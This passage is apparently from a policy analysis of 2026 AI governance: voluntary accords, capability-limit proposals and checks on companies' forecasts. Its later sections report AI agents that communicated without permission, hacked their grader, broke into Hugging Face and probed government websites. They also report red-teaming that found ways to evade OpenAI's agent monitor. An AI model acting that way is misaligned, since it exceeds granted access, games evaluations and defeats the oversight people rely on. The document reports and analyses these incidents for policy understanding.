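On the day Amodei published his principles, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

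In 2023, OpenAI suggested a yearly limit on capability growth but advised against trying to stop superintelligence. In 2026, Altman and Brockman treated never building it as better than losing control. Their warning was graver than anything Lehane told the White House in 2025, but an agreement among laboratories is not binding unless a government makes it so.

An agreement would also need a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

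perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and n is the number of tokens. If a model gives four correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

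Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program, and can make it much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If a law or an agreement capped only how well a model predicts text, a company could stay under the cap and keep improving its agents this way. That would be bad for anyone worried about the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them, because training on rewards can encourage that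 kind of cheating.

A company could game the test by training its model to predict text badly while preserving its other skills, making the model look weaker than it is. Comparing models with people is also difficult, because people don't normally assign probabilities to the next fragment of a text, and the result would depend heavily on which text the testers chose.

Kaplan's objections apply to the measure and do not weaken the case for shared limits. The alternative measures also have faults. Anthropic's framework counted training operations, which are a poor guide to how much a company later improves a model with reinforcement learning, and Hassabis's benchmark scores would depend on the choice of tests. Until the companies agree on a measure, a limit on how far AI may exceed people is too vague for officials to enforce.

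### The White House Accord, clause by clause

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new name for all AI, so the title does not imply that anyone had built a system smarter than people. Brockman signed for OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

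1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
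4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and committed to them regardless.

None of these clauses is enforceable. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that signatories face no stated consequences for ignoring the text. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can sue companies that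 deceive consumers, so it is one of the few agencies that might act on a broken public promise.

In July, Illinois had enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to hire independent auditors. For those companies, the Accord's third layer partly repeats the state requirement but carries no penalty. The third layer is also weaker than Amodei's first step, although he wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps". An auditor can visit once a year to check a company's controls, whereas an embedded evaluator would have continuing access to the training process. Under the fourth layer, the auditors report to the company's board, so officials may learn less from them than from the disclosures that SB 53 requires.

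Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the question of who audits the auditors a "giant loophole." Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule limiting the work to accredited firms, but the question is a good one. Anthropic's June framework would let an agency penalize a company for using an unqualified evaluator, but the Accord created no regulator to do that.

On December 3, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The dates let outsiders see whether a company has kept its promise, but missing a deadline still breaks no law. The sequence is also odd, because the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards.

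### The Paris Call

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

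The words "where appropriate" let a company decide that a particular model needs no outside test. The promise about alerts is firmer, because after a serious incident the other signatories would know whether they had been warned, though they would first have to agree on what counts as serious. In France, the duties in the EU's AI Act apply whether or not a company signed in Paris.

Compared with the companies' 2023 commitments to the White House, the Accord is more specific about who inside a company should check what, and the Paris Call brought in foreign governments, but neither made the promises enforceable.

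### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX

In July, Demis Hassabis had accepted Amodei's second step in principle when he suggested that his proposed standards body could coordinate a slowdown. But Hassabis wanted to keep a slowdown in reserve, while Amodei wanted one immediately. In September, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the Accord, which committed the company to controls and audits but not to a slower pace.

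Microsoft, where Mustafa Suleyman leads work on the company's own models, was not among the Accord's six signatories. In September it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code covers how models should behave and would not limit how fast Microsoft builds more powerful ones. The company was not yet using the draft in training.

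Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after the White House meeting that the Accord "is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, as Duball reported. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If Huang is right, companies can make AI safer and more capable at once and have little reason to slow down. Amodei, however, assumes in his essay that capabilities can advance faster than safety work unless someone restrains them. Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies building AI, and slower frontier development might reduce their orders.

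In November, during a public argument over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, supported keeping humans in charge, according to Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). Like OpenAI's statement five days later, his committed to an outcome, which a company could do without accepting any rule. The clearest evidence of SpaceX's position is Musk's signature on the Accord, though he had also praised Hassabis's plan in July.

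### Why a company might sign and still ask for a law

In June, OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for binding rules. By November, both had signed two sets of voluntary commitments.

A company can sign the Accord and still ask for legislation. The signatories left open the possibility of later legislation, and a company that wants mandatory audits loses nothing by promising to have audits now. Refusing would also have been risky, especially for Anthropic, which the Commerce Department had briefly forced to withdraw two models in June. Anthropic might have thought it worth promising to do what it was already doing in order to have a say in policy.

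The danger is that officials treat the promises as a substitute for a law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) described an administration that preferred working with companies to regulating them. Such an administration could point to the six signatures as proof that a law was unnecessary, and the companies' presence made that argument easier, whatever they wanted.

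The Accord had little legislation to displace at the time. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made the House's earlier AI recommendations obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Two months after he signed, Amodei was still asking for a law, and in more detail, which is hard to reconcile with using the Accord to avoid one.

His remarks to reporters at the White House, however, were much milder than his essay. After the meeting, Duball reported, he said that AI had "very real risks" and that people had not yet settled how to address them. He called for cooperation to win the AI race and to "win safely". The essay, published seventeen days earlier and still on his website, set out a plan for slowing the whole industry.

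### Regulatory capture and the problem of slowing down alone

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the proposals amounted to regulatory capture and that companies worried about speed could slow down without the government's help.

Whether a limit on AI progress protects the leading companies depends on its design. Suppose a leader scores 100 on a measure of capability and a challenger scores 80. If a law caps everyone at 110, the leader can gain only 10 points, while the challenger can gain 30 and catch up. If the law instead lets every company improve by at most 10 points a year, a leader that gains the full 10 each year stays at least 20 points ahead. Altman and Brockman's rising limits are closer to the cap. Amodei's principles include a speed limit, which could work like the yearly limit unless it applied only at the frontier.

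Compliance costs are the more familiar route to regulatory capture. A startup would find it hard to pay for evaluators and auditors, but the size thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most startups. An agreement among the largest companies to hold back their products would still resemble a cartel, which is a good reason for a government to supervise it rather than leave it to the companies.

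Sacks was right that a company can slow itself down, as Anthropic's delay shows, but its restraint does not bind its rivals. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability on day 100 and another company would reach it on day 103. If only Anthropic waits six weeks, the capability is delayed by three days, because the other company still reaches it on day 103. If both wait six weeks, it is delayed by 42 days.

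The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similar figure for the real case. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of the minimum delay. The estimate depends on the group's model of how AI research works, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had not waited. It also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six more weeks of security work could make Anthropic's own next model safer even if a rival's model came first.

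Amodei described how one company's restraint could spread through recruiting, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and says rivals become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This seems plausible for embedded evaluators, since a rival could let METR in without delaying a product. It is less plausible for a six-week delay, because a rival that doesn't copy it gains customers and a technical lead. Amodei wrote that the second step of his plan requires coordination across the industry, and that being ahead lets Anthropic raise standards at other companies but also accelerates the field.

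Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objected for a different reason. He argued that the companies should not be the ones to decide. On that view, it hardly matters whether Anthropic can slow down alone or whether its rivals would follow. A company that chooses its own pace can also choose when to speed up again, and people who would bear the consequences have no vote in either decision. Duball reported a related argument about the Accord from Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who said the costs of developers' unsafe decisions fall on the American people and called for liability and regulation.

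Sacks and Karpf both distrusted the companies' proposals, but their objections support opposite policies. Sacks's implies that the government should stay out and let worried companies act, while Karpf's implies that voluntary restraint cannot replace a public decision, however sincere the company. Altman had conceded part of Karpf's point in July, when he wrote that the most important decisions belong to elected representatives.

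### Loud warnings and uneven requests

The claim that companies play down the urgency of AI risks does not fit Anthropic in these months. Amodei described a specific catastrophe, said when it might become possible, and asked for a law that would slow his own company. The requests had become stronger since June, and he backed them with a delay that Anthropic presumably had commercial reasons to avoid.

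A company risks little by asking for a strict law when the president opposes one, though. Nobody could have enforced Amodei's five principles in December 2026, just as nobody could have enforced Altman's licences in May 2023. Anthropic was cautious about SB 1047 when a strong rule was close to becoming law, and only a bill with a similar chance of passing would show whether the company has changed. Its support for the Illinois audit law is the best evidence so far that it has, but audits burden a company much less than a limit on how fast it can develop AI.

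OpenAI's record for the period is more mixed. It acknowledged the danger, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and its June blueprint had asked for mandatory government tests. But its new proposal was for an agreement among laboratories, and its yardstick drew serious objections within a week. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX accepted controls and audits in a text that their leaders signed at the White House but that no authority could enforce. An official who relied on that text would have learned that frontier models carry cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that the companies had promised to check themselves.

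## Whether capability was overstated and danger understated

By December 2026, it was possible to check some of what the companies had told officials. If the companies had overstated capability, their forecasts should have proved wrong as the predicted dates arrived. If they had understated danger, AI should have proved more dangerous than they had told officials, or they should have known about problems well before officials did.

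### Forecasts of what AI could do

The table lists the companies' main forecasts about AI's abilities. Most come from testimony or official submissions, and the rest from public statements.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023: "conceivable" that AI exceeds expert skill in most domains within ten years | Too vague to score |
| OpenAI, March 2025: America is approaching AGI | Too vague to score |
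| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Not yet due; parts of the definition met |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI built by January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, March 2025: one training run needs about five gigawatts by 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman, May 2025: tools for sophisticated software engineering in 2025 | Met |
| Altman, May 2025: AI "may" bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026 | Met in mathematics |
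| Altman, May 2025: robots "could" take over routine physical tasks in 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman, May 2025: AGI by January 2029 | Not yet due; loose definition |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI, November 2025: very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones in 2028 or later | Missed, because progress was faster |
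| Hassabis, July 2026: AGI in "a few short years" | Not yet due |

Four forecasts, all from OpenAI, had reached their target dates. Three came true, and the fourth was wrong because OpenAI had expected too little progress. This counts against the criticism that companies overstate capability, but the sample is small and comes from one company, and a forecast that something "may" happen can hardly be wrong. The boldest claims, about AGI and powerful AI, are all either too vague to score or about dates that haven't arrived, so a critic can still argue that the companies exaggerated where nobody could check.

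Altman's forecast about software is the easiest to test. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Altman had not specified a success rate, so these results are good enough to count his forecast as met.

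By November 2026, the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was now doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Forecasters outside the companies had expected less. In January 2026, a METR researcher predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why that looked too low.

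ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, though it could change more if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

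### Mathematics, and what "powerful AI" would require

OpenAI's least accurate forecast was its cautious one, that AI would make "very small discoveries", and an official who had planned for that would have been badly unprepared. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In October, it released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium problem, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI published computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP,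 an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

Some critics were not persuaded by the summer's announcements. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender argued that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked and that recent hacking incidents resulted from poor security. They wrote in September, before most of the computer-checked proofs. A computer check can show that a proof is correct but not who deserves credit for it, and they had a point about credit. The expert committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof also wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). But specialists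 had looked for such a proof for almost fifty years, so it is hard to call the result unoriginal.

Anthropic's definition of powerful AI covered much more than mathematics. It required models to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and the best models now do so in some. These models have also partly met the requirement to work alone for days or weeks, since their time horizon of 27 hours is equivalent to more than three working days of human effort. However, a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works.

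Models are still weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this weakness holds across disciplines that depend on choosing good questions, the system Anthropic predicted did not exist in December 2026. The company had said "as soon as", so its date will be wrong only if 2027 also passes without such a system, and even then it could answer that it had named the earliest possibility.

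### How much AI research AI does

The companies' most important claim in 2026 was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its "research intern" goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

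The definition therefore depends heavily on the phrase "under human direction". OpenAI chose the definition and did the measuring, so this is weaker evidence than METR's. But OpenAI also published figures that count against the more dramatic interpretation. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

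Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI does in real research, based on OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google. He compared the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with an 80 percent success rate. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave about 26.7 hours for the best models of September, but he estimated about 12 minutes for OpenAI's real work, which is 133 times less.

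Part of that gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a researcher may give an agent a vague or impossible task on which no colleague would reach an 80 percent success rate either. The 26.7 hours is also an estimate from a different index, not a METR measurement. But even if the gap were much smaller, an official who read a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's job would be misled. METR warns against that reading, and the companies supplied the data that shows why, which suggests they were not set on exaggerating capability.

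The evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR spent several months examining the company's internal data and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase (findings summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The result surprised many outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

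Nobody outside the companies can fully check whether they overstated capability and understated danger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

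METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some independent support. In this small pilot, participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, which is about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot tested only one task with an easily measured result, and faster programming does not speed up research by the same factor when researchers are waiting for computing power. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, also found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer.

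On balance, Anthropic and OpenAI were right to tell officials in 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research. Some of their researchers also fear that this will lead to runaway self-improvement, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

### Why the economy has changed less

No company in the table gave officials a dated forecast for productivity or business profits, so we can't precisely score their accuracy on either. But Amodei said in June 2025 that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and Hassabis wrote of a change ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast. Someone who read either statement might have expected economic statistics to show some effect by now.

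The economic changes so far are modest. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). About a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau data cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

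Forecasts of AI's abilities could be accurate despite these figures. An AI system has to prove a theorem only once, and a computer can check the proof, whereas a billing department needs the right answer every time. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step process right 95 percent of the time, it completes the process without an error only about 60 percent of the time, and an employee who has to check every step may save little effort. METR also notes that most jobs involve working with other people and have no automatic test of success.

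Limited adoption then reduces the national gain. In a hypothetical country where firms using AI produce a quarter of all output and AI raises their output per hour by 10 percent, national output per hour rises by 2.5 percent. Spread over three years, that adds less than one percentage point a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. So far, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have been right to expect organizations to change slowly even as AI improves quickly.

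The criticism that companies exaggerated is therefore stronger for their claims about economic change than for their claims about AI's abilities. They were mostly right about what models would do on demanding tasks, but they often talked as though society would change just as quickly. Microsoft's comparison with electricity was a better guide to the pace of change, because factories took decades to reorganize around electric power.

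### Forecasts of danger

The companies, and the trade groups that lobbied against rules, also made predictions about risk.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: a substantial risk that within two to three years AI without safeguards supplies every missing step in making a biological weapon | Window closed in July 2026; evidence mixed |
| Amodei, July 2023: risks from truly autonomous AI come later, perhaps not much later | No date; the first major incident came three years later |
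| Trade and policy groups, 2024: the harms targeted by SB 1047 are "theoretical" | Wrong about autonomous attacks on computer systems |
| Amodei, August 2024: serious misuse possible "in as little as 1-3 years" | Window open until August 2027; the ability exists for cyberattacks |
| Amodei, September 2026: a swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Due between March and September 2027 |

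Biology is the hardest area to judge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the set. Those models date from the start of Amodei's window, so at the two-year mark his fear had not come true in the sense that matters most, which is whether an untrained person can do the work. But a trial of that size could miss a small benefit, and it did not test the models that appeared in the window's final year.

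Anthropic's judgements suggest that those later models were more dangerous. In September 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower risk threshold, which concerns weapons that already exist in some form. A company may do this because it cannot rule the danger out, so the decision doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 would have helped Hong's novices. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

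Nobody has used AI to cause a pandemic, but that does not refute Amodei's warning of a "substantial risk". The trial does make the early end of his timetable look too alarming, so Anthropic may have somewhat overstated the danger on biology, which is the opposite of the deflation critique.

The trade groups' error was more serious. The reported damage from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was far below the scale SB 1047 covered, but the attack showed that AI agents could break into another company's systems without being told to.

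### What OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some of the agents communicated without permission, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. The model most responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

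OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May. When the agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI opened a security investigation, repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders responsible did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the agents attacked Hugging Face within days.

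| What happened | When someone at OpenAI knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Agents communicated and reached the internet without permission | Late May | August |
| Agents compromised an internal OpenAI system | Early July | August 5 |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, which did not know who was responsible; July 21 from OpenAI |
| The same agents used accounts at four other services | By July 30 | By July 30 |
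| About 700 agents took part | By August 26 | August 26 |

OpenAI told the public a day after it connected its agents to the attack. Its staff may have needed luck to make that connection. Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the deflation critique, in which executives understand a danger and hide it. One team at OpenAI saw a warning sign eight weeks before the public disclosure, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand it. Officials were still as uninformed as if someone had hidden it. OpenAI published its blueprint for regulating frontier AI in early June, about a week after that team saw the first signs, and Altman joined world leaders at the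 G7 later that month. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is little help in such a case, because a company cannot report an incident that its leaders have not recognized.

OpenAI also had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. The company later calculated that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

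The scale of the attack on Hugging Face became public slowly. On July 30, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) still described a single agent. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covered a presentation that OpenAI gave at a security conference in early August. Four weeks after the July 30 article, a review by METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported. Altman visited Capitol Hill on July 29, when public accounts described one or two agents. If he knew more by then and did not tell legislators, that would be a clear case of understating danger, but no published evidence shows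 that he did. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) listed matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed after the August reports.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Gebru and Bender objected that talk of rogue models shifts responsibility from a company to its product. Their objection is partly fair, since OpenAI decided to test the models with weaker safeguards and to resume after the outage. Better security would have stopped the agents, but the incident is still evidence about AI, because less capable agents would not have needed stopping.

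### Government websites and gaps in monitoring

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had visited US government websites in ways it had not expected, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The agents had read public information, and OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed data. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, announced the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a simple attack on a Department of Education website. The attack failed, and the department found no effect on its systems, according to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

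Transluce had found some of the evidence on the open web and brought it to OpenAI. It also reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at sites in five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. OpenAI did not know about the incidents when they happened, and Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing them (The Irish Times, *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites*, 2026).

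So an outside group could tell the government something about OpenAI's agents that OpenAI had not known. *A Right to Warn* described a different problem, in which companies held information that officials lacked. A law requiring companies to share what they know would not have been enough in OpenAI's case. Officials would also have needed companies to watch their own systems, or outsiders with the access to do it for them.

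*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 22, 2026) describes a three-week test of the July version of OpenAI's monitoring system by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the system, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. In an August post, OpenAI had written that before the attack it was monitoring "many" of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. The two statements may refer to different systems or dates. If they don't, OpenAI overstated its oversight in that post, a month after the attack. OpenAI also wrote in the post that it now required monitoring of every reinforcement learning run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

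OpenAI gave the researchers access and METR published their findings, so officials learned about these gaps within about three months. Without outside access, officials might not have learned about them at all.

### What insiders see in unreleased models

Companies use their strongest models internally before selling them, and may never sell them. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an unreleased model, and METR's case for faster progress at Anthropic also relied partly on unreleased models. An official who judges AI by the products on sale will therefore have an outdated view of it, and may underestimate both its abilities and its dangers.

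Some insiders tried to correct that impression in public. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that might earn money, rent computers and operate beyond human control. These were among the most alarming statements anyone at OpenAI had made, and officials could read them the day they were published.

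Companies' lobbying did not always match their public statements. Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, said that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI resisted audits in those states in the same year that it supported them in Illinois and its chief scientist asked for binding rules.

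Officials may also know little about what AI companies' employees think should happen next. Axios reported in November that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). The employees' views matter to anyone writing rules about human control, even though they are not company policy, and a legislator would have learned of them from a journalist rather than from the company.

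Anthropic's redactions are a clearer case of withholding information. The company let METR publish its conclusion that progress had roughly doubled, so it did not hide the danger, but legislators cannot see most of the evidence. Naam called this irresponsible. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study at all and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full version. Anthropic said the details would help other developers move faster, but that reason does not apply to a confidential briefing for officials.

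### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded American companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual report called a 10-K. Investors can sue over false or incomplete statements, and the SEC can impose penalties. Officials have no comparable remedy for a one-sided policy submission, so a company that downplayed AI's dangers only to governments might describe them more fully in its 10-K.

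*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. Companies seem to have been quicker to warn investors about AI than to promote their use of it. About 26 percent mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, while 7 percent did the reverse.

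Many of the warnings were generic, and companies most often described legal and competitive risks, such as new regulation or a rival with better AI. Earlier studies of climate change and cybersecurity found that companies tended to understate risks until regulators demanded more, and the same may be happening with AI. But the law requires companies to disclose risks to the company and its shares. A copyright lawsuit clearly counts, while a pandemic that someone else causes with the company's model counts mainly because of the damages the company might have to pay. A brief mention of catastrophe in a 10-K would therefore not show that executives thought it unlikely.

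The study also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which would provide the sharpest comparison, because both were still private in 2024. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company's November 2 securities filing showed quarterly revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

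Those commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A company that privately expected AI to stall would have had little reason to make them, so they are good evidence that Anthropic believed the forecasts it gave officials. They also give Anthropic a much stronger reason than it had in 2023 to want those forecasts believed, because it now has far more to lose if customers or governments decide that powerful AI is decades away.

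## What officials took from the messages, 2023 to 2026

Both critiques are partly claims about officials' beliefs. To prove either one, someone would have to show what officials believed and where they got the idea, because officials can ignore a company's exaggerations or be wrong for reasons unrelated to companies. There is little public evidence on either point.

### Ranking the evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on what persuaded officials, from strongest to weakest:

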